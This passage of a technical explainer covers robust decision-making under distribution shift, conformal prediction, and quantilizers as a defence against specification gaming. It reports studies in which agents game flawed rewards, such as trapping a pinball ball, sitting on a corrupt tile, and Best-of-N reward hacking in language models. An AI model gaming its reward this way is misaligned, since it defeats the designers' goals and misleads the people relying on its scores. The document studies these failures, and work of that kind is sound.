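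A trained network meets the constraint only approximately. Kiyani and colleagues allow for this by letting each expectation differ from zero by a small tolerance. If the forecast is decision-calibrated, trusting it instead of using the robust policy then loses at most an amount proportional to this tolerance and to the number of actions.

A larger problem is that decision calibration may not survive a move to a different population. At the hospital, forecasts that were too low for children might have balanced forecasts that were too high for adults. These errors would no longer balance at the clinic, where children are six times as common. If the mistake rate for each kind of scan stays the same, the hospital's guarantee becomes E_test[h(f(x))·(Y − f(x))/w(x)] = 0, where w(x) is the same weight that converted the audit. Decision calibration at the clinic requires the unweighted average to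 be zero, which this doesn't guarantee.

### Decisions from prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that give a set of possible labels for each case instead of a single one. For a chest scan, the set might be "pneumonia or COVID-19". If new cases come from the same source as the data used to set up the method, the set C(X) contains the true label Y with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is a moment constraint too, because the probability is the expectation of an indicator function that equals 1 when Y is in C(X) and 0 when it isn't:

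E[1{Y ∈ C(X)}] ≥ 1 − α.

The best way to act on such a set depends on what the decision-maker wants. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* considers someone who wants a promise in each case that the utility will be at least a stated amount, and who accepts that a fraction α of these promises will fail. This decision-maker wants the promised utility to be as high as possible on average. The minimax policy is then to choose the action with the best worst case among the labels in the set. Labels outside the set don't matter, because the decision-maker doesn't care how badly a failed promise turns out.

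A decision-maker who minimises expected loss does have to care. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, calculate the largest expected loss of an action when the only known fact is that the label lies in the set with probability at least 1 − α. Let "in" be the action's largest loss for labels inside the set and "out" its largest loss for labels outside. The worst-case expected loss is

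in + α·max(0, out − in).

The adversary puts probability 1 − α on the worst label inside the set. It puts the remaining α on the worst label outside the set if that increases the loss, and on the same inside label otherwise. The best action minimises the resulting expected loss.

One of their experiments uses chest X-rays with four possible labels: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. A high-stakes version multiplies the losses from serious errors by ten. If a patient's prediction set contains only "normal" and α is 10%, the high-stakes losses give the following results.

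| Action | Loss if normal | Largest loss otherwise | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 70 | 14.2 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 70 | 14.2 |
| Additional testing | 6 | 3 | 6 |

A rule based only on the outcomes in the set sends the patient home. Wang and Dobriban's rule calls for more tests, because a 10% chance of losing 100 outweighs the loss of 6 from testing a healthy patient. With the original losses, the largest loss from taking no action is 10 instead of 100, so the worst-case expected loss is 1 and both rules send the patient home.

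The experiments follow the same pattern. Wang and Dobriban built prediction sets suited to their rule, then compared the sets and rule together with the earlier paper's method over 20 random splits of the data. With the original losses, the two methods had similar worst-case expected losses. Wang and Dobriban's had a slightly higher average test loss but made fewer critical mistakes, defined as choosing the worst possible action for a serious condition. With the high-stakes losses, the earlier method got sharply worse as α grew, while Wang and Dobriban's remained stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Results were similar on a toy driving task, where the earlier method's average loss started to rise once α passed about 3%.

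Wang and Dobriban's proof of optimality assumes that the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α for every kind of case. Each kind then has its own constraint, so choosing a policy in advance gives the same answer as choosing after seeing the case. The assumption also lets the adversary choose which cases arrive, and the guarantee is for the worst kind of case. Conformal methods usually guarantee coverage only on average over all cases, and Wang and Dobriban rely on experiments to show that the rule works well under this weaker guarantee.

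The difference would matter a great deal at the clinic. A method with 95% coverage at the second hospital could miss the true label for every child, because children are only 5% of that hospital's patients. If the chance of a miss stays the same for each kind of scan, coverage at the clinic could fall to 70%. In general, if the miss rate at the hospital is α, the largest possible miss rate at the clinic is the power of the best test of size α for telling the clinic's scans from the hospital's. We calculated this power as 48% for α = 20%, so sets that contain the true label for 80% of patients at the hospital might contain it for only 52% at the clinic.

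## Other limits on the adversary

Taylor's budget limits only the average cost of the classifier's mistakes. The hospital may also know, for example, that no mistake costs more than a certain amount, or that very costly kinds of scan are rare. Each such fact restricts the adversary in its own way and changes how we should measure the difference between the clinic's patients and the hospital's.

The examples below use the second hospital's audit and a fee of 5. The density ratios are 0.57 for adults without implants, 1.2 for adults with implants and 6 for children. With a budget on the average, always using the classifier costs at most 6ε, because the largest ratio is 6.

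### From budgets to distances

Suppose instead that the hospital can bound the root-mean-square cost, √E_train[c(x)²], by ε. Squaring penalises the adversary for concentrating costs on a few cases. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_test[c(x)] = E_train[w(x)c(x)] ≤ √E_train[w(x)²] × √E_train[c(x)²].

The χ² divergence is the training average of (w(x) − 1)². Since w(x) averages 1 over the training distribution, E_train[w(x)²] equals 1 + χ². The cost of always using the classifier is therefore at most ε√(1 + χ²), and the adversary reaches this bound by making c(x) proportional to w(x). *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) lists this result in a family that bounds an average under one distribution by a moment under another and a divergence between the two.

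Hölder's inequality extends the argument to other powers. If (E_train[c(x)^m])^(1/m) is at most ε for some m > 1, the largest possible cost is

ε × (E_train[w(x)^n])^(1/n), where 1/m + 1/n = 1.

The second factor is the dual norm of the density ratio. As m falls to 1, n grows without limit and the norm approaches the largest ratio, which is Taylor's case. As m grows, the norm falls towards 1. *Infrafunctions Proofs* uses the same inequality, and attains it with the same kind of function, for an agent that is unsure of its utility function. For a policy that sometimes abstains, we replace w(x) with π(x)w(x) throughout.

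An exponential moment is stricter than any power. Choose a scale η, in units of cost, and suppose that E_train[exp(c(x)/η)] is at most exp(ε/η). Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, gives

log E_train[exp(c(x)/η)] ≥ E_test[c(x)/η − log w(x)].

The test average of log w(x) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the expected cost at the clinic is at most ε + η·KL. This bound is the inequality half of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making* (2024) states the full formula, in which the KL divergence equals the largest value of E_test[h] − log E_train[exp(h)] over all functions h. The adversary reaches the bound with c(x) = ε + η log w(x), provided none of these costs is negative. If any are, the bound is higher than the worst-case expected cost.

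The table applies each budget to a clinic that always uses the classifier, with ε = 1 and η = 1. The costs are for adults without implants, adults with implants and children, in that order.

| What the hospital knows | Largest expected cost at the clinic | Value | Adversary's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most ε | ε × largest density ratio | 6 | 0, 0, 20 |
| Average at most ε, no cost above 5 | ε × conditional value-at-risk of w at level 1 − ε/5 | 2.4 | 0, 3, 5 |
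| Root-mean-square cost at most ε | ε√(1 + χ²) | 1.55 | 0.37, 0.78, 3.88 |
| Exponential moment at most exp(ε/η) | ε + η·KL (an upper bound, exact here) | 1.37 | 0.44, 1.18, 2.79 |
| No cost above ε | ε | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The earlier bound of 2.5 from the total variation distance is a simple upper limit on the second row. The correspondence also goes beyond this list. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) shows that each risk measure built on a divergence belongs most naturally with a particular Orlicz space, a set of random variables whose large values satisfy a growth condition.

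Every row implies an average cost of at most 1, so the later rows differ from the first only in what else the hospital knows. This extra knowledge can matter more than the mix of patients. If the root-mean-square cost is at most 1, the clinic has no reason to ask the radiologist, because the costs the adversary would choose never reach the fee of 5. The clinic would ask only if the fee were below 3.88.

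At a fee of 3, for example, the clinic would use the classifier for all adults and 52% of children, with a guaranteed cost of 1.47. This policy is still a clipped rule. If a policy uses the classifier only some of the time for a kind of scan, the adversary's cost for that kind must equal the fee, or the clinic could do better by changing the probability. Under the root-mean-square budget, the adversary's cost is proportional to π(x)w(x), so π(x)w(x) is the same for all these kinds of scan. That value again serves as d, and here it is about 3.1.

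### Capping the cost of a mistake

If we keep Taylor's budget on the average and also cap individual costs at any level above the fee k, the guaranteed cost does not change.

Capping costs at k or higher doesn't change the lowest worst-case cost a policy can guarantee. An adversary who has to choose c first gains nothing by setting a cost above k, so its best cost function already satisfies the cap. At the clinic this function is (0, 3, 5), which still forces a cost of at least 2.4 on every policy. The clinic's old policy still guarantees a cost of at most 2.4, because a cap can only remove options from the adversary.

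A cap does help a clinic that follows some other policy. If no scan can cost more than 10, always using the classifier costs at most 3.6 instead of 6. The same cap changes the minimax regret policy from using the classifier for a quarter of the children to using it for half. Under Wald's criterion, the policy changes only when the cap is lowered to the fee of 5. Using the classifier then never costs more than asking, so the clinic can use it for everyone. The guaranteed cost falls only if the cap is below the fee.

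A cap also makes little difference to cases that training could never have produced, such as the Soviet tanks under cloud. With a cap of a million, relying on the system in such a case could still cost a million, so the decision-maker should ask a person unless the fee is higher than that.

### Several training distributions

A classifier may have passed audits at more than one hospital. Taylor thought the additional bounds from these audits should make it possible to rely on the classifier more widely, but did not work out how. The method for a single audit also works for several.

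Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the training distributions, and ε₁, ε₂ and so on their budgets. Suppose we find non-negative multipliers λ₁, λ₂, … such that

π(x)p_test(x) ≤ λ₁p₁(x) + λ₂p₂(x) + … for every x.

Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding over all cases shows that the use cost is at most λ₁ε₁ + λ₂ε₂ + …. By linear programming duality, the smallest bound of this kind equals the worst case when there are finitely many kinds of scan. For given multipliers, the clinic should again make each use probability as large as the inequality permits:

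π(x) = min{1, Σ λᵢpᵢ(x)/p_test(x)}.

It then chooses the multipliers that minimise k·E_test[1 − π(x)] + Σ λᵢεᵢ. The policy is Taylor's rule for a mixture of the training distributions, with weights proportional to the multipliers. An audit that doesn't help gets a multiplier of zero.

The table shows how the clinic's policy would change if one more audit also found an average cost of at most 1. The mixes list adults without implants, adults with implants and children.

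| Additional audit | Its mix | Average of the costs (0, 3, 5) there | Use for children | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| General hospital | 75%, 15%, 10% | 0.95 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Orthopaedic hospital | 50%, 45%, 5% | 1.6 | 0.12 | 2.05 |
| Children's hospital | 10%, 0%, 90% | 4.5 | 1 | 1.47 |

Another audit lowers the guaranteed cost only if it rules out the adversary's current best cost function. The general hospital sees twice the second hospital's share of children, but the costs (0, 3, 5) would average only 0.95 there, so its audit does not lower the guaranteed cost. A clinic that can commission one more audit should look for patients among whom those costs would have a high average.

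The orthopaedic hospital's audit improves the guarantee but makes the clinic use the classifier for fewer children. Before the audit, the adversary could add up to 1.2 through adults with implants, and using the classifier for a fifth of the children did not raise that maximum. With the audit, the adversary can add at most 0.74 through adults. The clinic can keep the overall maximum at 0.74 by using the classifier for only 12% of children, and the reduction in the worst case is larger than the extra fees.

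### Adversaries limited to simple or learnable costs

The adversary can assign very different costs to two scans that look alike, unless we treat them as the same case. For example, if we knew that scans of patients with implants and scans of children were equally risky, the two groups together would have a density ratio of 2, and always using the classifier would cost at most 2.

A milder assumption is that similar cases have similar costs. In Dudley's example of two narrow bell curves with centres 1 unit apart, an unrestricted adversary forces a cost of about 160 times the training budget ε. Suppose that moving x by one unit can change the cost by at most 2ε. Each test case corresponds to a training case one unit away, so the average cost is at most ε + 2ε = 3ε. This bound depends on the Wasserstein distance, which is 1, instead of the density ratio. A slight difference in brightness between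 two scanners would therefore no longer ruin the guarantee.

Both cases use an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over all functions in a chosen class. Functions whose slope is at most 1 give the Wasserstein distance, and functions between 0 and 1 give the total variation distance. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) derives the best possible lower bound on a divergence when one of these metrics is known. Inverting this bound limits what a restricted adversary can gain when we know only the divergence. The paper's method recovers a result for sub-Gaussian costs, roughly those with tails no heavier than a bell curve of standard deviation σ. For such costs, the expected cost at the clinic is at most ε + σ√(2·KL), or 1 + 0.86σ.

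A comment under Taylor's post on quantilizers proposed limiting the adversary to cost functions that are efficient to compute and possible to learn. The commenter saw no practical algorithm that would do well against every possible cost function, and no normal way to train a system whose objective nobody can evaluate. With the restriction, one could train the adversary and the agent in parallel, for example by gradient descent. At the clinic, one network would search for harmful cost functions that satisfy the audit, while another adjusted the use probabilities. The restricted adversary would have to find a good test, discoverable by a learning algorithm, for telling the clinic's scans from the hospital's, rather than the best possible test.

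This would make the method usable on real images, where nobody can write down the density ratios, but it would weaken the guarantee. The classifier's true costs may not be learnable, since the hospital might already have corrected any mistakes that a program could easily predict. Gradient descent may also miss the worst cost function within the permitted class. Any harmful cost function it finds proves that the policy's worst case is at least that bad, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on how bad the worst case can be.

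### Penalties as hidden adversaries

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Designers often add a regulariser, which is a penalty for moving away from a base distribution p₀ over actions. With a KL penalty of strength η, the program looks for the distribution p over actions that maximises

E_p[r(a)] − η·KL(p‖p₀),

where r(a) is the reward for action a. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved for a general class of penalties that the resulting policy is also optimal against a worst-case adversarial reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which changes to the reward the adversary can make.

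For the KL penalty, the answer follows from the exponential budget. Let the true reward be r(a) − Δ(a), where the error Δ may be negative, unlike the clinic's costs. The adversary may choose any error for which

E_p₀[exp(Δ(a)/η)] ≤ 1.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula then shows that E_p[Δ(a)] is at most η·KL(p‖p₀). The adversary reaches this limit with Δ(a) = η log(p(a)/p₀(a)), so it lowers the reward most for the actions whose probability the program has raised most. The penalised reward is therefore the lowest true reward that any permitted error can produce. In a task with many steps, the condition applies in each state separately.

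Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. Suppose the base distribution gives each action probability one half. With η = 1, the best policy takes the first action 57% of the time. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.14 and raises the other's by 0.16, so both end up at 0.96 and the program can't gain by changing its probabilities. With η = 0.1, the best policy takes the first action 95% of the time and the guaranteed reward rises to 1.04, but the guarantee covers a smaller set of errors.

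The same pattern appears in a small grid world where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary reduces the reward for moving towards it and increases the reward for moving towards the water.

Other penalties imply other sets of errors. A penalty of η/2 times the χ² divergence protects against every error that satisfies

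E_p₀[Δ(a)] + Var_p₀(Δ(a))/(2η) ≤ 0,

as one of Ohnishi and Honorio's inequalities shows after rescaling. So the KL penalty corresponds to a limit on an exponential moment, and the χ² penalty to a limit on a mean and a variance. (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses the χ² divergence, for errors limited by a correlation.) Both belong to the α-divergences, a family with the KL divergence at α = 1 and half the χ² divergence at α = 2. In their two-action example, Brekelmans and colleagues found a wider set of permitted errors than the KL penalty's at α = −1 and a narrower one at α = 3.

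The form of the penalty affects the guarantee even when it doesn't change the policy. Many designers reward entropy, a measure of how spread out the program's choices are, instead of penalising the KL divergence from a uniform base distribution. The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same policy. But in the two-action example with η = 1, the entropy objective has a value of 1.65. This is more than either action earns, so it can't be a guarantee about the original rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that, under the entropy objective, the policy is robust only to increases in reward.

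More generally, the LessWrong post *infrafunctions and robust optimization* states that, under mild conditions, any concave way of scoring probability distributions is equivalent to taking the worst case over some set of utility functions. The post leaves open which set would make an agent use softmax, a rule that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their values. The exponential condition above describes one such set, because the best policy under a KL penalty has p(a) proportional to p₀(a)exp(r(a)/η).

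A designer who adds a KL penalty to make training more stable therefore also gets a guarantee. But the guarantee is useful only if the reward's actual errors satisfy the condition, and choosing η for stability does not ensure that they do.

### Which budget does the evidence support?

A bound on the average needs the least evidence. Suppose one scan in a thousand is of a rare kind on which the classifier always makes a mistake with a cost of 1,000. These scans add 1 to the average cost, but they raise the root-mean-square cost to about 32 or more and make the exponential moment enormous. An audit of 1,000 random scans has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the hospital will underestimate the average by about 1 and the other two quantities by far more. A small sample can't establish the stronger budgets unless the hospital has another reason to rule out rare, very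 large costs.

The hospital also has to distinguish the losses it observes from the expected costs c(x). If 5% of scans lead to mistakes that cost 20 each, the average loss is 1 and the root-mean-square loss is 4.47. The root-mean-square of c is at most 4.47 too, but this bound only limits the cost of always using the classifier to 6.9, which is worse than the 6 we get from the average alone. The root-mean-square of c might be as low as 1, if the mistakes are spread evenly over the kinds of scan. The hospital could estimate it from pairs of patients with the same kind of scan, because the product of their two independent losses averages c(x)². But a hospital that can group its scans this way could publish the average loss for each group, which would help the clinic more.

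Knowledge about extreme costs can rule out some budgets. Suppose the share of scans with an expected cost above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. The mean square is then 3, so a χ² budget gives a finite bound on the average cost. But every exponential moment is infinite, so a test distribution can have a tiny KL divergence from training and still have an infinite average cost. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) cites work on when a divergence ball includes models with an infinite mean. *What's in a ball?* (2015) recommends polynomial divergences, which use powers of the density ratio, when the reference model has a power-law tail like this one. It finds that KL balls allow a broad range of tails around a light-tailed model, and that neither type of divergence suits reference models with tails between these two cases.

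A cap can come from outside the data. For instance, if the cost that matters is the hospital's liability, a contract can limit it. A cap can also help to establish the budget on the average, because the simplest uniform convergence result assumes that losses lie in a known range when it sets the margin for sampling error. So a cap far above the radiologist's fee still helps to estimate ε, even though it doesn't change the guaranteed cost once ε is known.

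Collecting any of this evidence may be dangerous. The hospital can run the classifier on old scans and compare its answers with a radiologist's, without treating anyone based on its mistakes. A comment under *infrafunctions and robust optimization* points out that this may not be possible with an agent that acts in the world. Estimating its average performance would require running it many times, and those runs would include some of its most dangerous behaviour.

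## Choosing actions instead of accepting predictions

The clinic decides only whether to use the classifier on the scans of the patients who arrive, whereas an agent that acts in the world chooses the actions themselves. To avoid dangerous trial runs, a designer can start from actions that people already take, whose average cost is known from experience. These actions and their frequencies make up the base distribution p₀, which takes the place of the training distribution.

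Suppose the clinic wants a program to write its weekly staff rota. The managers have always written the rotas by hand, and the rotas they tend to write form the base distribution. The program scores each rota from 0 to 10 for the number of patients it would let the clinic see, and the scores of the managers' rotas are spread evenly over this range. But the score leaves out some problems, such as exhausted nurses or a night with nobody who can restart the scanner. The clinic estimates that these problems cost the managers' rotas 0.5 points on average, but it doesn't know which rotas have them.

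A program that picks the highest-scoring rota may find one that scores 10 because one nurse works 36 hours without a break. The managers would almost never write this rota, so its hidden cost could be enormous and still add very little to their average of 0.5.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer draws an action at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by estimated utility. In symbols, it chooses action a with probability

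- p₀(a)/q if a is above the threshold that marks off the best fraction q;
- 0 if a is below the threshold;
- whatever probability is left over if a is at the threshold.

A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the managers. As q approaches 0, it behaves more like a maximiser that can only choose rotas the managers might have written.

An older proposal is the satisficer, which takes the first action whose estimated utility exceeds some value. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists satisficers and quantilizers together as agents that optimise less strongly. A satisficer would choose the 36-hour rota if that were the first acceptable one it found. It might also build a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser would meet almost any threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very rare under the base distribution. For example, if the managers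 would hand the job to a maximiser once in 10,000 weeks, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 1,000 weeks. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents, so the protection depends entirely on such actions being rare under the base distribution.

### Why the best agent is a quantilizer

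Let u(a) be the estimated utility of action a and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative and averages at most ε under the base distribution. The agent chooses a distribution p over actions to maximise the worst-case value of E_p[u(a) − c(a)].

The proof begins like the one for the classifier. Suppose we want the agent's expected hidden cost to be at most ε/q, whatever the cost function. This requires

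p(a) ≤ p₀(a)/q for every a.

If some action exceeded this limit, the adversary could put its whole budget on that action and push the agent's expected cost above ε/q. Conversely, if every action stays within the limit, the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. So 1/q plays the same role here as the multiplier d did for the clinic.

To maximise estimated utility under this limit, the agent should give the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. They do so when the chosen actions make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and the result is the quantilizer. Any other distribution within the limit moves probability from actions above the threshold to actions below it, which cannot raise the estimated utility. The clinic's clipped rule had a different shape because the clinic was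 penalised for every patient it turned away, whereas the agent can drop low-scoring actions without penalty.

For the rotas, the best fraction q has an average score of 10 − 5q, so the quantilizer guarantees an expected utility of at least

10 − 5q − 0.5/q.

| q | Average score | Largest hidden cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 0.32 | 8.42 | 1.58 | 6.84 |
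| 0.1 | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 9.75 | 10 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 50 | −40.05 |

The guarantee is highest at q = √0.1, or about 0.32. As q falls below that, the average score keeps rising while the guarantee collapses, so a clinic that watched only the scores would see no reason to stop lowering q. *Embedded Agency* compares this danger to turning a knob that seems to improve performance until it leads to failure, possibly suddenly.

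No agent can guarantee more than 6.84, because the adversary can give every rota that scores above 6.84 a hidden cost equal to the excess. A score of 10 then costs 3.16 and a score of 7 costs 0.16. The adversary may choose these costs because they average 0.5 over the managers' rotas, and they leave no rota worth more than 6.84. The guarantee equals the threshold score here, as it does whenever the best q is below 1. The threshold t is the value at which E_p₀[max(0, u(a) − t)] equals ε.

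A commenter under the LessWrong post *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile, since the very highest scores are the most suspicious. But the average of 0.5 doesn't show which rotas have the hidden costs. If the clinic skipped the top 5% of rotas and drew from the next 32%, the average score would drop by 0.5 and the largest hidden cost would stay at 1.58, so the guarantee would fall to 6.34. Skipping the top makes sense only if the clinic has some evidence that high scores are less reliable. If it knew the whole distribution of errors, it could pick the action with the highest expected utility and wouldn't need to randomise.

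### An estimate with a bounded average error

We can also read the score as an estimate of everything the clinic cares about. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. Let f(a) be the true utility of an action, and suppose that the estimate u(a) is accurate on average over the base distribution:

E_p₀[|u(a) − f(a)|] ≤ ε.

The estimate u(a) may now be too high or too low. But an adversary who wants to hurt the agent has no reason to make any action better than its estimate, because this would help the agent and use up part of the allowed error. So in the worst case f is never above u, and the difference u(a) − f(a) is a non-negative hidden cost with an average of at most ε. The best agent is therefore again a quantilizer.

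Suppose the agent may also do nothing, with a utility of 0. If it acts with probability α, its worst-case utility is α times the quantilizer's guarantee. It should therefore always act if the guarantee is positive and never act if it is negative. Acting some of the time has no advantage here, unlike at the clinic, where a partial policy for children helped because the adversary had to divide one budget among several kinds of patient. In the rota example, the agent should do nothing if the average error could be more than 5.

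Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a closely related problem in which an imperfect reward model scores a language model's responses to a prompt. They assume a bound on the squared error of the scores, averaged over the responses that the language model normally gives.

If the root-mean-square error on the rotas is at most 0.5, the best guarantee rises to about 8.04, because this condition is stronger than a limit on the average error. The best agent then draws only from rotas that score above 8.04, and multiplies each one's base probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds 8.04. Huang and colleagues derive a distribution of this form from a χ² penalty, and their proposed algorithm samples from it. A quantilizer instead multiplies the probability of every action above its threshold by the same factor.

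### When hidden reward can be positive

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered the case where the part of the reward that the designer left out can be good as well as bad. In Carey's robust reward problem, an action's true reward is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent can compute, and a hidden reward, which it cannot. The designer supplies demonstrations, and their distribution is used as the base distribution. The only guarantee about the hidden reward is that it averages at least −ε over the demonstrations. The idea is that a good teacher may forget to mention a requirement but will usually meet it when demonstrating the task.

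The best strategy depends on the limits of the hidden reward. The table applies Carey's results to the rotas, with ε = 0.5.

| Limits on the hidden reward | Best strategy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilize with q = 0.32 | 6.84 |
| Never above 1 | Quantilize with q = 0.55 | 5.52 |
| None | Imitate the managers | 4.5 |
| Never below −3 | Pick the highest score | 7 |
| Never below −10 | Imitate the managers | 4.5 |

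If the hidden reward is never positive, the problem is Taylor's. If it can be as high as some positive value b, the guarantee is weaker, because the adversary can put hidden benefits on rotas the quantilizer never chooses to offset larger hidden costs on the rotas it does choose. The largest hidden cost rises from ε/q to (ε + (1 − q)b)/q. The best q also rises, and once b reaches 4.5 the clinic can do no better than imitate its managers.

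With no limit, every strategy except exact imitation can lose any amount. For example, the adversary could attach a hidden loss of 100 to every rota in the top 32% and a hidden benefit of about 46 to all the others. The managers' average hidden reward would still be −0.5, but a quantilizer with q = 0.32 would lose 100 every week.

The last two rows limit the loss but not the benefit. Picking the highest score guarantees 10 minus the largest possible loss, and imitation guarantees 4.5. The clinic should therefore pick the highest score if no rota can lose more than 5.5, and imitate otherwise. Carey's theorem is worded as if no strategy could beat either guarantee. The proof shows only that no strategy can beat the larger of the two, which is enough to rule out quantilizing.

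A limit on losses matters less if the hidden reward is also never positive. The adversary's best cost function takes at most 3.16 from any rota, so a limit above 3.16 leaves the guarantee at 6.84 and quantilizing remains optimal. If the limit is below 3.16, the clinic should pick the rota with the highest score. Quantilizing is therefore useful for tasks where a single action can go badly wrong but can't turn out much better than it looks.

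Carey also concludes that methods that maximise a weighted sum of imitation and optimisation can be vulnerable to the adversary, because they usually settle on one action. If the actions form a continuum, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the adversary can assign it an unlimited loss. Randomising over a range of actions avoids this, for the same reason the clinic's coin toss helped.

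### Experiments with quantilizers

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea before Carey did, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They put an agent on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. One other tile was corrupt, so the agent observed a reward of 1 there although the true reward was 0. Empty tiles gave 0.1. The quantilizing agent explored the grid, picked a tile at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold δ, and stayed there. The researchers compared it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, over 100 runs of a million steps each.

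The table gives the average true reward. The last column is our own calculation of what an agent would earn by choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt one.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did about as well as an even choice when there were two or four goal tiles, but often much worse when there was only one. Its results varied widely between runs because an agent that stays on one tile earns either about 0.9 or nothing. The experiment confirms that quantilizing works when good options outnumber corrupt ones, but it doesn't test whether they do in realistic tasks.

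Carey used larger problems and human demonstrations. Each of the three environments was an existing game or simulation with a flawed explicit reward.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Explicit reward | True reward | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
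| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score, less a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers were neural networks that Carey trained to copy the best fraction q of the demonstrations, ranked by explicit reward. Carey compared them with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the explicit reward. The results cover values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs for each. (The methods section gives a narrower range, from 0.125 to 0.5.)

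In all three environments, the reinforcement learning agent earned a high explicit reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than it did. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

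The results also don't match the theory. Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, but it has a guarantee only in pinball, the only one of the three in which the hidden reward is never positive. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while the networks only approximated one from a sample of demonstrations. Sample size may be part of the reason, since the best 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 in Hopper but only about 4 in pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from.

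#### Tests on language models

More recent experiments use Best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Like a quantilizer with q = 1/N, Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the language model, so the hidden cost is at most N times the base average. But its average score is lower than that quantilizer's. If the rota program picked the best of N random rotas, the average score would be 10N/(N + 1). The best guarantee would be 6, with N equal to 3 or 4, compared with 6.84 for the best quantilizer.

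Huang and colleagues tested Best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of mathematics questions. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. Their own algorithm, which has a separate setting for caution, didn't lose accuracy this way as the number of responses grew.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same eventual fall in true reward and studies ways to stop before it happens, which it calls hedging. In one of its experiments, the scores were misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Even so, hedging raised the expected reward by 10% compared with plain Best-of-N once N reached about 50. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of responses unlike the language model's usual ones.

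These experiments support the premise of Taylor's argument, since scores that were accurate on typical responses became misleading under strong selection. They are weaker evidence for quantilizers in particular, because none of these methods draws evenly from a top fraction of responses.

### Where the base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if we can't vouch for any particular apple. But the paper asks where we would find a trusted distribution, how we would estimate its expected error, and how we would choose an acceptable level of risk.

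Opinions differ on how hard it is to build a quantilizer. A comment on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training one an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But one commenter under *Explained Simply* proposes training a language model to imitate people, sampling from it to find the score that marks off the top fraction q, and then sampling again until a response exceeds that score, which takes about 1/q attempts on average. Another commenter there expects such a system to be easy to make today but to perform poorly.

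Both views can be right, because sampling is easy but establishing the guarantee is hard. The program would sample from a learned imitation of the managers. If the imitation makes some dangerous rota ten times as likely as the managers would, the bound on the hidden cost becomes ten times as large. An imitation can be good on ordinary rotas and still make errors this large on rare ones. A comment under *Explained Simply* notes that language models have learned from a great deal of fiction, which may distort their predictions of what people would do.

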